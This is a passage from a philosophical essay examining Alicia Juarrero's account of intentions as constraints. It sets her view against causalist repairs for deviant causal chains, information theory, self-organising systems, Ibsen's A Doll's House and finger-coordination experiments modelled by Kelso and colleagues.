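Bishop developed an answer of this sort in *Natural Agency* (1989), ten years before Juarrero's first book. He requires the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, the movement would have differed to match. The climber's movement fails this test because, if he had intended to lower his companion gently to a ledge, the thought might have unnerved him just as much and made him drop his companion anyway.

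Sensitivity also helps with the case of the wild pigs, where guidance did not. If the gunman had aimed at somebody else, the pigs would still have trampled the same man, whereas a marksman's bullet goes where he aims it. Similarly, if the nephew had been planning to kill his aunt, he would have driven just as badly and hit the same pedestrian.

However, a movement can be sensitive to an intention by way of another person. Suppose the climber's nerves no longer reach his hand, and a surgeon reads his intentions from a scanner and stimulates the muscles to match. If she decides on each occasion whether to carry out his intention, she seems to be the one who moves the hand. To deal with such cases, Bishop adds the condition that any feedback the movement depends on must go to the agent's own central mental processes, not to someone else's. If the surgeon is replaced by a device that always produces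 the intended movement, the climber seems to move his own hand, though by an unusual route.

The American philosopher Alfred Mele concentrates on how the movement begins. In an ordinary action, the intention to do something now directly starts the signals to the muscles, then helps to sustain and guide the movement. In the climber's case, nervousness comes between the intention and the movement. Since something always comes between an intention and a muscle, Mele needs a way to distinguish nervousness from the usual events in the nerves. One of his suggestions, as Keil describes it, concerns agents whose motor system shuts down if anything foreign interferes with the normal process of guidance. Such an agent could not count as having acted by dropping his companion out of nervousness. Mele concedes that he has only stipulated these agents, and he leaves open whether human beings are built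 like this, but the suggestion shows what a physiological answer might look like.

Another repair uses a general principle about causation. In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell argues that three well-known deviant cases all violate Stephen Yablo's principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Roughly, a cause should include what the effect depended on and leave out what made no difference. If a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet card, the card's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. Similarly, any sufficiently frightening thought might have loosened the climber's grip, so the wish to drop his companion is too specific to be the cause. This works well for a nervous climber, but it is less clear what to say about one who stays calm in every other danger and trembles only at the thought of letting go.

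Together, these proposals already require most of what Juarrero says is missing: a cause that lasts, a movement that matches the intention, and corrections on the way. Her objection is good against a theory in which the intention only triggers the action, but causalists don't have to hold such a theory. The need for guidance also doesn't show that the cause isn't an efficient one, any more than feedback does in a thermostat. When Anna steadies her tray, her intention and what she sees at each moment together cause the next movement of her hands.

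Juarrero would answer that an intention is an organised whole that includes the movements themselves, so it isn't one item in a series. The trigger objection does not establish this claim, which is about how complex systems work. Before making that claim, Juarrero uses information theory to say what must pass from an intention to the behaviour.

### Noise and equivocation

The American mathematician Claude Shannon developed information theory in the 1940s for telephone and telegraph systems. The philosopher Fred Dretske used it in 1981 to explain knowledge and belief, and Juarrero adapts his account to action. In Dretske's account, information typically flows from the world to a person, who learns something, while Juarrero considers the flow from a person's intention to her behaviour.

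Information theorists measure how much an event narrows down the possibilities. An event with probability p generates log₂(1/p) bits of information. Suppose Anna's cooker has four burners with a knob for each, and she is equally likely to intend to light any of them. Each intention has a probability of 1/4, so forming one generates log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

She turns the right knob 90% of the time. The rest of the time she confuses the knobs, and is equally likely to turn any of the three wrong ones, so each has a probability of 1/30. If we see which knob she turned, we can be 90% sure which burner she meant, but some uncertainty remains. On average it amounts to:

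0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 3 × (1/30) × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

About 0.63 of the original 2 bits are lost, and 1.37 reach her behaviour. The loss is called equivocation, and it measures how uncertain we still are about her intention once we know her behaviour. Noise measures how uncertain we are about her behaviour when we know her intention. Both are 0.63 bits in this example, but they can differ.

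| What Anna does | Equivocation | Noise | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns the right knob | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Turns the right knob 90% of the time | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.37 bits |
| Always turns the right knob, with either hand at random | 0 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Has only two knobs, each of which lights two burners | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the third row, we count the choice of hand as part of her behaviour. In the last row, each movement is compatible with two intentions, as with von Wright's man at the cupboard.

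Juarrero holds that behaviour is action if and only if it flows "unequivocally" from a cognitive structure, and does so because of that structure's meaningful content. Collier calls this solution extremely clever. It requires the information in the cause to be present in the result too, so results that follow from an intention by accident do not count as actions. It also makes the connection between intention and action both causal and logical, which would partly reconcile Davidson and von Wright.

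If "unequivocally" means without any equivocation, the condition is too strict. When Anna turns the wrong knob, she still turns it on purpose, thinking it belongs to another burner. Her slips in 10% of cases also shouldn't cast doubt on the 90% in which she does what she meant to do. The theory's measures, in bits, are averages over many occasions, but the climber let go only once. To apply the theory to him, we have to ask what he would have done if he had intended something else. Bishop asks the same question in his test of sensitivity.

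### Trembling that carries information

Suppose the climber trembles and lets go whenever he intends to drop his companion, and never otherwise. His behaviour then indicates his intention perfectly, with no noise or equivocation, and it brings about what he intended. But he still cannot help trembling, and the reliable link to his intention does not make the trembling an action.

Juarrero might reply that we have considered too few intentions. Suppose the climber could have any of four, all equally likely: to hold on, to let go at once, to count to ten and let go, or to lower the other man slowly to a ledge. If each of the last three makes him tremble and drop the man at once, his behaviour carries only about 0.81 of the 2 bits of information about which intention he has. So the measure does show that ordinary trembling is a crude response, and trembling fails Bishop's test for the same reason.

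We can imagine a stranger case, in which each of a climber's intentions produces its own kind of trembling, and each kind happens to have the intended result. The trembling would then carry all 2 bits of information about his intention. One could say that trembling is just this man's way of carrying out his intentions. I would be more reluctant to say so if nothing corrected the trembling when a gust of wind swung the rope, and we can't tell from the amount of information in the four cases whether anything would.

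Corrections raise a further difficulty for the measure. When Anna carries her tray with the same intention on two evenings, her hands move differently because the glasses slide differently. If we describe her behaviour as movements of her hands, these differences count as noise, since they don't come from her intention. A person who walked stiffly ahead and let the glasses fall would produce less noise. The noise disappears if we describe Anna's behaviour as bringing the drinks to her guests. This description is more sensible, but we choose it because we already know what she was trying to do.

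Information can also be present without the right causal connection, as when a barometer reading carries information about a storm without causing it. Similarly, if some earlier event in the brain produced both an intention and a movement, the movement could carry information about the intention. Juarrero avoids this by requiring the behaviour to flow from the intention because of its content, but this requirement relies on the causal meaning of "flow from" and "because".

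Juarrero thinks information theory is an incomplete account of action, and she turns to complex systems to fill three gaps. One is where the information begins. When a neighbour warns Anna about pollen and she leaves the window shut, we can trace the information back to the neighbour, or to the trees. Collier asks why the chain should start in the agent rather than in her surroundings, and the theory's calculations give no reason to start it with Anna.

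Another gap is that the calculation starts with four possible intentions and ends with one without explaining how Anna settled on that burner or why these four were the possibilities. According to Collier, Juarrero answers that decisions are active processes in the brain that create information by reducing the alternatives, rather than merely filtering a ready-made list. Collier finds some of her details vague or unlikely but thinks the basic idea is promising.

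The last gap is that the number of bits doesn't capture what an intention means. An intention to warm some soup and an intention to burn down the house both yield 2 bits if each is one of four equally likely alternatives. But Juarrero needs the content of the intention to make the difference to what Anna does.

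## How does Juarrero explain action through constraints?

When Anna carries a tray of drinks, her intention has to keep shaping movements that are already carrying it out. Juarrero thinks philosophers have struggled to make sense of this because they kept Aristotle's principle that nothing moves or changes itself in the same respect. Aristotle allowed that a doctor can cure himself, but the doctor cures as someone who knows medicine and recovers as someone who is ill. In *Downward Causation*, Juarrero also quotes Aristotle's remark that an organic unity cannot act on itself, "for it is one and not two different things". The principle has some force because, as she explains in the podcast interview *BI 174 Alicia Juarrero* (Brain Inspired, 2023), a thing that caused itself would apparently have to exist both before and after itself.

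If the principle has no exceptions, the cause of an action must be something other than the action, and an organised whole cannot influence its own parts. Juarrero's counterexample is self-organisation, in which many parts form a common pattern without anyone arranging them.

### Can a system cause itself?

Her simplest illustration is a shallow pan of water on an even heat:

1. The water at the bottom becomes warmer than the water at the top. While the difference is small, heat passes upwards by conduction and the water stays still.
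2. Warm water is lighter than cold. Now and then a chance disturbance lifts a little of it, but friction and loss of heat soon stop it.
3. Beyond a certain difference in temperature, the warm water keeps rising. Cooler water sinks to take its place, warms up and rises in turn, so the movement reinforces itself.
4. The whole layer divides into rolling columns, often six-sided, each containing billions of molecules. Physicists call them Bénard cells.

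A molecule in such a cell can no longer move independently of its neighbours. According to Juarrero, the molecules produce the pattern, which then restricts what they do.

Juarrero admits that the pan is not a case of true self-cause, because the cook chooses the pan and supplies the heat. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across several sciences, similarly notes that whether Bénard cells exist, and what they are like, depends on how the fluid interacts with the walls of its container. Juarrero therefore classes the cells with machines, whose boundaries someone or something else sets, and looks for self-cause in chemistry.

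There she finds autocatalysis, in which a substance helps to produce more of itself. Her example is the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture that changes back and forth between red and blue. She gives a simplified scheme with four steps:

1. A → X
2. B + X → Y + Q
3. X → P
4. Y + 2X → 3X

The last step starts with two molecules of X and ends with three, so the more X there is, the faster the mixture can make X. Juarrero argues that the steps here create the conditions for one another, and no outside agent has to shape them. The mixture still needs a supply of A and B, and she accepts that all such systems depend on energy from their surroundings.

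But no molecule of X makes itself, since each new one comes from molecules that were already there. If we date every event, as we did with the thermostat, the mixture's earlier state brings about its later state, and Aristotle's principle still holds. In the interview, Juarrero speaks of wholes that "simultaneously" constrain their parts. That would be a real exception, but neither the pan nor the chemical mixture seems to be an example of it. Her account of action probably doesn't need one, because it relies mainly on the claim that a system's own organisation, and not only something outside it, can explain what it does next.

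### Measuring two kinds of constraint

Juarrero describes the influence of a whole on its parts as a constraint. She distinguishes two kinds, following Lila Gatlin, who applied information theory to biology. A context-free constraint makes some possibilities more likely than others, whatever else is happening. In English, for example, *e* is more common than *z*. A context-sensitive constraint makes the probability of one thing depend on another. For example, *n* is very likely to follow the letters *t-i-o*.

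We can measure both in a source that produces only two letters, A and B. If the letters were equally likely and independent of each other, our uncertainty about each would be 1 bit. Suppose instead that A occurs 75% of the time, and that it follows another A with probability 0.9 but follows B with probability only 0.3. (The figures are consistent, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.)

If we ignore the order of the letters, our average uncertainty about the next one is:

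0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

The context-free constraint is therefore worth 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

Now suppose we know the previous letter. After an A, the uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits. After a B, the same calculation with 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.88 bits. Since A comes up three times as often as B, the average is:

0.75 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 0.88 ≈ 0.57 bits

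Knowing the previous letter has reduced our uncertainty from 0.81 to 0.57 bits, so the context-sensitive constraint is worth 0.24 bits. Other sources have the two constraints in different proportions:

| Source | Context-free | Context-sensitive | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A coin that lands on A 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |
| The source described above | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
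| A and B in strict alternation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing but A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, a bit of either kind of constraint removes a bit of uncertainty, which doesn't support Juarrero's claim that we can add more context-sensitive constraints than context-free ones without restricting the source too much. The real advantage of context-sensitive constraints is that they can combine parts into larger structures. Letters that depend on one another can form words, and words can form sentences, whereas a coin's tosses remain separate events however biased the coin is. In the interview with Brain Inspired, Juarrero says that context-free constraints alone would produce only clumps.

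### How can a restriction create possibilities?

Juarrero argues that constraints can create options as well as remove them. The way the tibia connects to the knee, for instance, lets the lower leg bend backwards but not forwards. If all constraints only removed options like this, she argues, organisms would be able to do less and less as they developed. But a person can write a book, and the ball of cells that person grew from could not. Similarly, the workers in a beehive lose the ability to reproduce, but the hive can do much that a single bee cannot.

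Constraints restrict how parts can be arranged, but Juarrero points out that the new possibilities they create belong to a different level of organisation from the restricted ones. Without constraints, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred As and Bs. With the two constraints above, nearly everything the source produces comes from a set of roughly 2⁵⁷ strings. Similarly, a loose knee would allow the leg more positions than a working one, but nobody could stand on a leg that folded in every direction. We can walk partly because our joints limit how our legs move.

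This seems right and fairly modest. Juarrero also says that self-organisation enlarges a system's phase space, the set of states it can be in, but this is less helpful. Anna's walking is also a state of her cells, which could in principle have been in that state without any constraints making it likely. Her walking is still real, and the constraints let her do reliably what would otherwise be a freak coincidence.

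*The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) adopts Juarrero's claim that constraints act as causes. It distinguishes structural constraints, which stay the same over time, from signalling or controlling constraints, which change. The knee joint is a structural constraint on this classification. An intention would have to be a controlling constraint, since Anna can form one and give it up within a minute.

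### Valleys and ridges

Juarrero uses the picture of a landscape to show how constraints affect behaviour over time. Each point on it stands for a state the system could be in, and the system tends to move downhill.

| Feature | What it represents |
|---|---|
| A valley | An attractor, a state or pattern of behaviour to which the system tends to return |
| The depth of the valley | How strong a disturbance must be to dislodge the system |
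| The width of its floor | How much the behaviour can vary within the pattern |
| The height of a ridge | How unlikely the system is to switch to another pattern |

A system with no tendencies at all would have a perfectly flat landscape, but Juarrero thinks such a system is impossible. The landscape also changes with experience. When a person learns something, new valleys form or old ones deepen, so their past affects what they are likely to do now.

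Suppose Anna sees a neighbour on the other side of the street. Let *x* stand for her tendency to approach him, with negative values for turning away, and suppose that *x* changes at the rate

x − x³ + c

where *c* represents the influence of an intention to greet him. Before she forms any such intention, *c* is 0, and the rate of change is zero when *x* is −1, 0 or 1. If a small disturbance moves *x* away from 1 or −1, it returns, so these are valleys. The point 0 is the top of a ridge, where the slightest disturbance sends her one way or the other. Now she decides to greet him, and *c* rises to 0.5. The valley on the negative side disappears, and wherever *x* starts, it moves to about 1.19. Even if Anna had begun to turn away, she would turn back.

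The example is far too simple to be a theory of greeting, but it shows how an intention could change what a person is disposed to do without specifying each movement. However, the equation would be the same if *c* stood for a steady push, so a landscape with valleys is not in itself evidence that an intention is a constraint rather than a force.

### From an intention to a greeting

For Juarrero, behaviour is an action when self-organised processes involving consciousness and meaning bring it about and regulate it, so that it "satisfies the meaningful content" of those processes. The intention must start the behaviour, keep it on course and make it fit what the person intends.

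Anna could wave to her neighbour, call out, walk on or turn away. With some invented probabilities, her decision to greet him might have this effect:

| | Before she decides | After she decides |
|---|---|---|
| She waves | 25% | 55% |
| She calls out | 25% | 40% |
| She walks on | 25% | 4% |
| She turns away | 25% | 1% |

The decision reduces our uncertainty about what she will do from 2 bits to about 1.26. Juarrero connects this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions narrow the options we then consider. Once Anna has decided to greet the man, she no longer deliberates about whether to ignore him, though she still has to decide how to greet him.

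Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether she will wave or call out, and circumstances can settle that. She waves if he is looking at her, calls if he is looking the other way, and waits if a bus comes between them. Her intention makes her movements depend on where he is and what he can see or hear, even though it contains no instructions for what to do about a bus. This dependence makes the constraint context-sensitive.

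It usually doesn't matter which nerve cells are involved, either. Juarrero holds that several different patterns of brain activity could carry out the same intention, and that some of the same cells could also take part in a muscle spasm. She finds something similar in chemistry, where an autocatalytic loop can replace one kind of molecule with another that works better and keep running. In Anna's case, it matters whether the activity in her brain carries out her intention to greet the man.

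The definition has a sensible consequence for side effects. Suppose Anna knows that calling out may wake the baby in her neighbour's pram. If she calls anyway, Juarrero would say that she has, in a secondary sense, chosen to wake it. If she didn't know there was a baby in the pram, she hasn't chosen to wake it in any sense.

But the condition that behaviour must satisfy the intention's content is too strict. If the man across the street turns out to be a stranger who looks like her neighbour, Anna hasn't greeted the person she meant to greet, yet she waved on purpose. It doesn't fully solve the problem to say that she also intended simply to wave, because a person can fail at even the simplest thing she intends, as when she tries to lift a numb arm. It would be better to require only that the intention regulates the behaviour towards what would satisfy it. The climber's trembling would still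 not count as an action, because his intention doesn't regulate it.

Juarrero says that all self-organising structures, including hurricanes, are goal-directed, though not all of them have intentions. This is a broad use of "goal", since a hurricane can keep its form while warm water supplies it with energy, but it is hard to say what would count as a hurricane doing this wrongly. She also says that behaviour is freer the more firmly the agent's higher levels of organisation control it. But an alcoholic's craving can be very firmly established, and we don't think it makes him free. She would need to explain why the craving does not belong to those higher levels, perhaps by appealing to what he values when he reflects on his life.

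### Enabling, constitutive and governing constraints

By 2023, Juarrero was applying the idea of constraints to subjects ranging from lasers to legal systems. She told the Brain Inspired podcast that she had meant her first book as a case against the analytic philosophy of action, and only later saw how much more widely the idea applied. She now calls context-free constraints "context-independent", because people had objected that nothing is free of context. She thinks she had neglected these constraints, which include temperature differences, gravity and the walls of a container. They make some possibilities more likely than others before any parts have begun to depend on one another.

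Her new terms mostly divide up the context-sensitive constraints. Juarrero defines enabling constraints as those that link separate things at the same scale. The resulting web of dependence makes up the new whole, and so she calls it constitutive. The same web also regulates the parts, and in that role it consists of governing constraints. Penguin's summary of the book puts them in order: enabling constraints produce coherence, constitutive ones maintain it, and these become the governing constraints. Applied to the pan of water and to Anna's greeting, the scheme looks roughly like this:

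| Constraint | The pan | The greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Context-independent | The heat from below and the shape of the pan | The length of Anna's arm and the width of the street |
| Enabling | Rising water and sinking water come to depend on each other | Her gaze, arm and voice come to depend on one another |
| Constitutive | The rolling pattern | The organised greeting |
| Governing | The pattern keeps each molecule circulating | The intention adjusts her arm to where her neighbour is |

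In Juarrero's example, a group of soldiers marches in step across a bridge. Their common rhythm can bring down the bridge, which no soldier could do alone, and it also sets each soldier's pace. She warns against treating the rhythm as something separate from the soldiers. This is wise, but it makes the word "governing" harder to understand. A soldier in a column of a hundred keeps in step because he hears and feels the other ninety-nine, and it is not obvious that the rhythm of the whole column, which includes his own steps, does anything more.

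Juarrero's *Context Changes Everything* also has whole chapters on catalysts, on how systems persist, and on studies of the brain before a delayed movement. The book extends her 1999 account of action more than it revises it. A later monograph, whose introduction she has released as a preprint, discusses the history of Anglo-American philosophy. Juarrero argues there that philosophers rejected relations of interdependence in general, and so dismissed thinkers such as Whitehead and Foucault as a matter for other departments. This may help explain why philosophers of action were slow to take up constraints, but it adds no new argument that intentions are constraints.

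### Why did Nora leave?

At the end of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora Helmer walks out on her husband Torvald and their children. Juarrero says nobody could have predicted this, yet by the time the door slams we understand it. She takes this kind of understanding as a model for explaining actions, and contrasts it with deduction from laws.

For ordinary behaviour, Juarrero proposes that we interpret a person as we interpret a text. We guess someone's character from a few of her actions, use that guess to understand a new action, and revise the guess if the new action doesn't fit. The explanation then describes which alternatives the person had in mind, which she took at each point, and how far her intention or her circumstances determined what she did. For example, Anna waved because she wanted to greet her neighbour, and she used her left hand because she was carrying shopping in her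 right.

Juarrero thinks this is not enough when a person changes so much that her old character no longer explains what she does, as when an alcoholic gives up drinking for good. Such a change corresponds to the disappearance of old valleys and the formation of new ones. To explain it, we have to tell a story with three elements, which we can find in the play:

1. The story must describe what made the old pattern unstable. Years before, Nora forged a signature to borrow money for a journey that saved Torvald's life. Now the lender is threatening to expose her.
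2. It must identify the event that tipped the balance. Torvald learns of the forgery and thinks only of his own reputation. When the danger passes, he forgives her as if nothing had happened.
3. It must follow the path that the change then took. Nora takes off her party costume, sits her husband down to talk for the first time in their marriage, and leaves.

This story is a good explanation, and not just a list of events, largely because it shows what made a difference. Nora had hoped that Torvald would take the blame, and if he had, she would probably have stayed. Juarrero accepts this kind of reasoning, and says that her view of explanation is close to that of David Lewis, who analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them. A defender of Woodward's theory could therefore accept the story as a causal explanation.

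Stories also have a weakness. They can help us understand why someone acted as they did without showing that they had to, and once we know how a story ends, we can easily mistake one kind of understanding for the other. For a German production of *A Doll's House* in 1880, Ibsen reluctantly wrote another ending, in which Torvald makes Nora look at their sleeping children and she cannot bring herself to go. Almost everything before it is the same. Most people find the original ending more convincing, but many would find the other one intelligible too.

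### Do unpredictable changes defeat laws?

Juarrero also defends her preference for stories by arguing that nobody can predict how a complex system will reorganise itself, and that deduction from laws therefore cannot explain the change. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation by laws could also have served as a prediction. If they were right, a change that is unpredictable in principle would have no such explanation.

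Juarrero's favourite physical example, convection, does not fully support her, because physicists can calculate when it will begin. In a layer of water half a centimetre deep between two flat plates at room temperature, it begins when the bottom is about 1°C warmer than the top. The required difference falls with the cube of the depth, so doubling the depth cuts it to an eighth. In the equation for Anna's greeting, too, we can calculate that the valley for turning away disappears once *c* passes about 0.385, and the same equation holds before and after the change.

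We often cannot predict which way a particular column of water will turn, because that depends on tiny disturbances. If the laws are deterministic, a complete description of the water would still determine the direction, and we cannot predict it only because we cannot measure the water precisely enough. We might even identify the disturbance afterwards and use it to explain the direction. Juarrero goes further and says that not even an omniscient observer could predict the outcome in a stochastic system, one that involves real chance. In such a system, the laws might only give each direction a probability of 50%. Hempel's statistical explanations are supposed to make an event probable, and this one would not, so here she has a good objection to his model. But if the outcome was pure chance, a story would not explain it either, because we could report that the water turned left but not explain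 why it did not turn right.

She also claims that no law or formula could describe such a change more briefly than the change itself, and that this is why novels and plays explain personal transformations better than laws do. But a play is much shorter than the change it explains. *A Doll's House* makes sense of an eight-year marriage in one evening. If so short a description can explain Nora's decision, most of the details did not matter, and we can't rule out in advance that a generalisation might pick out those that did.

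Juarrero would reply that when a system reorganises itself, new properties appear that the old laws have no terms for. Laws about the movements of single molecules have no term for a convection cell, for example, and laws about nerve cells have none for a marriage. In her interview with Brain Inspired, she therefore expects science to find mainly local laws, each holding within one kind of organisation. She worries that people will laugh at her for defending "a local science", but many respectable laws are local. Galileo's law of falling bodies holds only near the earth's surface, and it still explains why a dropped stone lands after two seconds.

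Juarrero cites the snowflake as something whose shape records its history. To explain why one snowflake grew long branches and another became a small column, we have to say what temperatures and humidity each met as it fell. We also rely on what researchers have learned by growing ice crystals under controlled conditions. We need the history to know what happened to this snowflake, and the regularities to know why it mattered. Explanations of actions may be similar, except that the regularities about people are looser and we learn most of them by living with other people. Her argument therefore gives us a reason to doubt that there are universal laws of action, as Davidson also did, but not to give up generalisations altogether.

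### What reviewers made of the theory

Collier calls Juarrero's 1999 book the most original approach to explaining action he has seen, and thinks anyone interested in the subject should read it. He agrees that some account of complex systems is needed to explain how an agent can start an action. However, he finds the chapters on earlier theories tedious and full of red herrings, though he thinks somebody had to do the work. He also agrees with critics that much of the technical apparatus is unnecessary for a theory of action. He hopes for a further book that defines action and decision more explicitly.

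I think that last request is the most important. Juarrero's definition refers to dynamics that involve consciousness and meaning, but it offers no way to recognise them except by finding out what the person intends. Until we have another way, her theory will be easier to apply to actions we already understand than to doubtful cases. Collier mentions attractors that researchers had found in simple games between people, or between people and machines, as a sign that some of her claims might be testable.

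*Self-Organization, Action Theory, and Entrainment*, another review essay, makes the more basic objection that Juarrero treats lived experience as a product of the organisation of complex systems and not as a source of change, which turns action into a mere by-product. That would contradict her aim of showing that wholes and intentions are *not* mere by-products. The objection isn't quite fair, since a product of one process can be a cause in the next, as a fire started by a spark causes smoke. But it is reasonable to ask what consciousness contributes to her account, because her definition of action depends on it, yet she says she is only speculating when she lists it among the properties that self-organisation produces.

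### Two remedies

Von Wright and Juarrero agree that an intention is not a separate event that knocks the body into motion. They also agree that we often have to know a good deal about a person's life to understand what she is doing. Von Wright said that the intentionality of behaviour is its place in a story about the agent, and Juarrero wants explanations of action to take the form of stories. But they make different changes to the picture they both reject:

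| | Von Wright | Juarrero |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intention cause the action? | No | Yes, as a constraint |
| What do we need to revise? | The idea that every good explanation is causal | The idea that every cause is a push |
| How are intention and action connected? | We cannot make sense of one without the other | The intention organises the movements that carry it out |
| What does the brain explain? | Why the arm rose | How the person carried out her intention |
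| Which things have goals? | Human beings, who act for reasons, and animals in a weaker sense | All self-organising systems, though few have intentions |

The difference matters in one of von Wright's own examples, in which a man reaches for a book just as a secret injection raises his arm. Von Wright thought the man had acted. On Juarrero's definition, the man did not raise his arm, because his intention neither started nor regulated the movement, and her answer seems better.

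The assassin who does not shoot was a serious problem for von Wright because he needed a necessary connection between intention and action. On Juarrero's account, an intention only has to make some actions much more likely and others much less likely, so a person may occasionally fail to act on it for no apparent reason.

This advantage also creates a problem for Juarrero. If the assassin's intention can exist without the action, the two are logically independent in the way Hume required, and the intention could be a cause in the ordinary sense that causalists have in mind. Juarrero could insist on a closer connection by saying, with Searle, that the intention is *in* the action. But if the intention is simply the pattern of Anna's movements as she waves, it is no longer clear how it can also cause them. Juarrero does better to say that Anna's intention at one moment shapes her movements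 at the next.

Like von Wright, Juarrero became more relaxed about the word "cause". In the interview with Brain Inspired, she offers to leave the word to those who use it for efficient causes, and to speak of influence by constraints instead. They would still disagree about why Anna's arm went up when she waved. Von Wright explains the movement by Anna's nerves and muscles alone, whereas Juarrero thinks Anna's intention also helps to explain it.

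## Do experiments support treating intentions as constraints?

The equation for Anna's greeting was only an illustration, but researchers have fitted equations of the same kind to real movements. In their favourite experiment, a person points both index fingers forward and moves them from side to side. If the fingers move in parallel, like windscreen wipers, one moves towards the middle of the body while the other moves away from it, which researchers call the anti-phase pattern. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers move inwards together and then outwards together.

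Fuchs and Kelso (2009) write in *Movement Coordination* that people who start in anti-phase and move faster and faster eventually switch to the in-phase pattern without meaning to. Slowing down again does not bring the anti-phase pattern back. People who start in phase stay in phase at any speed.

### Why the anti-phase pattern breaks down

In 1985 Hermann Haken, J. A. Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of this switch. It has a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In-phase movement corresponds to φ = 0 and anti-phase movement to φ = π, or half a cycle. The height of the landscape at φ is

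V = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

and φ moves downhill at the rate

−dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. This rate is zero at both 0 and π, so the fingers could in principle stay in either pattern. Whether they return to anti-phase after a small disturbance depends on a and b:

1. Suppose a disturbance moves the fingers slightly away from anti-phase, so that φ = π + δ, where δ is small.
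2. Then sin φ is about −δ, and sin 2φ is about 2δ.
3. So δ changes at the rate aδ − 4bδ, or (a − 4b)δ.
4. The disturbance dies away only if a − 4b is negative, which means that b/a must be greater than 1/4.

Near the in-phase pattern, the same steps give a rate of −(a + 4b)δ, so disturbances there always die away. In the model, b/a falls as the fingers move faster. If a is 1 per second, a small disturbance of the anti-phase pattern develops like this:

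| b/a | Rate of change of δ | What happens to the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slow movement) | −δ | It halves in 0.7 seconds |
| 0.3 | −0.2δ | It halves in 3.5 seconds |
| 0.25 | 0 | It neither shrinks nor grows |
| 0.2 (fast movement) | 0.2δ | It doubles in 3.5 seconds |

Fuchs and Kelso's model implies that just before the switch, people will take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, and their fingers will wobble more. Experimenters have observed both. Fuchs and Kelso point out that we would have no reason to expect anything unusual just before the switch if the brain simply had a program for each pattern and changed programs at a certain speed, much as an automatic gearbox changes gear. These observations are good evidence for the model, but they concern a switch that nobody intended.

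### Switching on purpose

Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement*, asked four people to switch deliberately. Each trial went as follows:

1. A metronome set the pace for ten cycles and then fell silent.
2. The person kept up the pace for ten more cycles, either in phase or in anti-phase.
3. A tone gave the signal to change to the other pattern at once.
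4. The person kept up the new pattern for another twenty cycles.

Cameras followed small infrared lights on the fingers. The switching time ran from when the fingers left the old pattern until the relative phase had settled to within 15° for two cycles. All four people took longer to change from in-phase to anti-phase than the other way round, about twice as long on average.

To explain this, Kelso and colleagues added a term for the intention:

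−a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ − c sin(φ − ψ)

Here ψ is the relative phase that the person intends, and c is the strength of the intention. (The full equation also includes random noise.) They took a = 1 and b = 0.5 from the earlier experiments on unintended switches, and set c to 10. With these values, small deviations from each pattern change at the following rates:

| What the person intends | Near in-phase | Near anti-phase |
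|---|---|---|
| No particular pattern | −3δ | −δ |
| To move in phase | −13δ | 9δ |
| To move in anti-phase | 7δ | −11δ |

A minus sign means that the fingers return to the pattern. Without an intention, both patterns are stable. When a person decides to switch, her current pattern becomes unstable and only the intended one remains stable. She leaves anti-phase faster than in-phase, since 9 is greater than 7. Her fingers also wobble more in anti-phase before the switch, so they are likely to start further from the exact anti-phase pattern, which also speeds the switch. The model gives average switching times of 0.41 seconds from anti-phase to in-phase and 0.85 seconds from in-phase to anti-phase.

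The sizes of these times are a weak test, because Kelso and colleagues chose c to make them roughly right. The difference between the two directions is a better test, because it depends on values they had already obtained from other experiments.

Four people is a very small sample, but later work mostly supports the result. Maslovat (2017), in *Response preparation and execution during intentional bimanual pattern switching*, reports that switching to anti-phase typically takes significantly longer, and cites a 1990 study by John Scholz and Kelso among the evidence. In that study, people switched at six different speeds, and the speed made little difference to how long they took. But in at least one experiment, which used a visual signal, switches took equally long in both directions.

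If an intention to keep moving in anti-phase were as strong as the intention to switch, c would outweigh a whatever the value of b, and nobody with that intention would lose the pattern by speeding up. Yet people do lose it. They may not be trying hard to keep it, or an intention to change may briefly be stronger than an intention to carry on, and the equation is consistent with either explanation.

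### A constraint or an ordinary cause?

The equation fits much of Juarrero's account. The intention changes which patterns are stable, and the body's existing tendencies still affect how the person carries it out. In the model, the person can also hold a pattern that would otherwise be unstable, as long as c is greater than a − 4b. The modellers also use Juarrero's word. Kelso and Zanone (2002) include "perceptual, intentional, and intrinsic constraints" among the conditions that influence coordination.

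A causalist can accept all of this. The model is an ordinary differential equation in which the position of the fingers and the person's intention at one moment determine, apart from noise, how the fingers move at the next. As with Anna's greeting, a mechanical push could add the same term to the equation. Juarrero and the causalist will calculate the same switching times whether they call that term a constraint or a cause, so this experiment doesn't favor either view. To choose between them, we would need a case where their predictions differ.

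The experiment does give some support to their common view that intentions make a difference to movement. The tone seems to change the person's movement by changing what she intends to do, since the same tone leads to opposite changes depending on which pattern she has been keeping up. This is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. For up to about a second, she intends one pattern while her fingers are still switching from the other, so the intended and actual movements can differ.

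Von Wright could reply that nobody measured the intention separately. Kelso and colleagues inferred which pattern people intended from the instructions, assuming that people understood and cooperated. They also assumed that the intention took effect when the fingers began to leave the old pattern. The data therefore can't show that an intention existed before the movement changed, and the strength of the intention is whatever value roughly reproduces the switching times.

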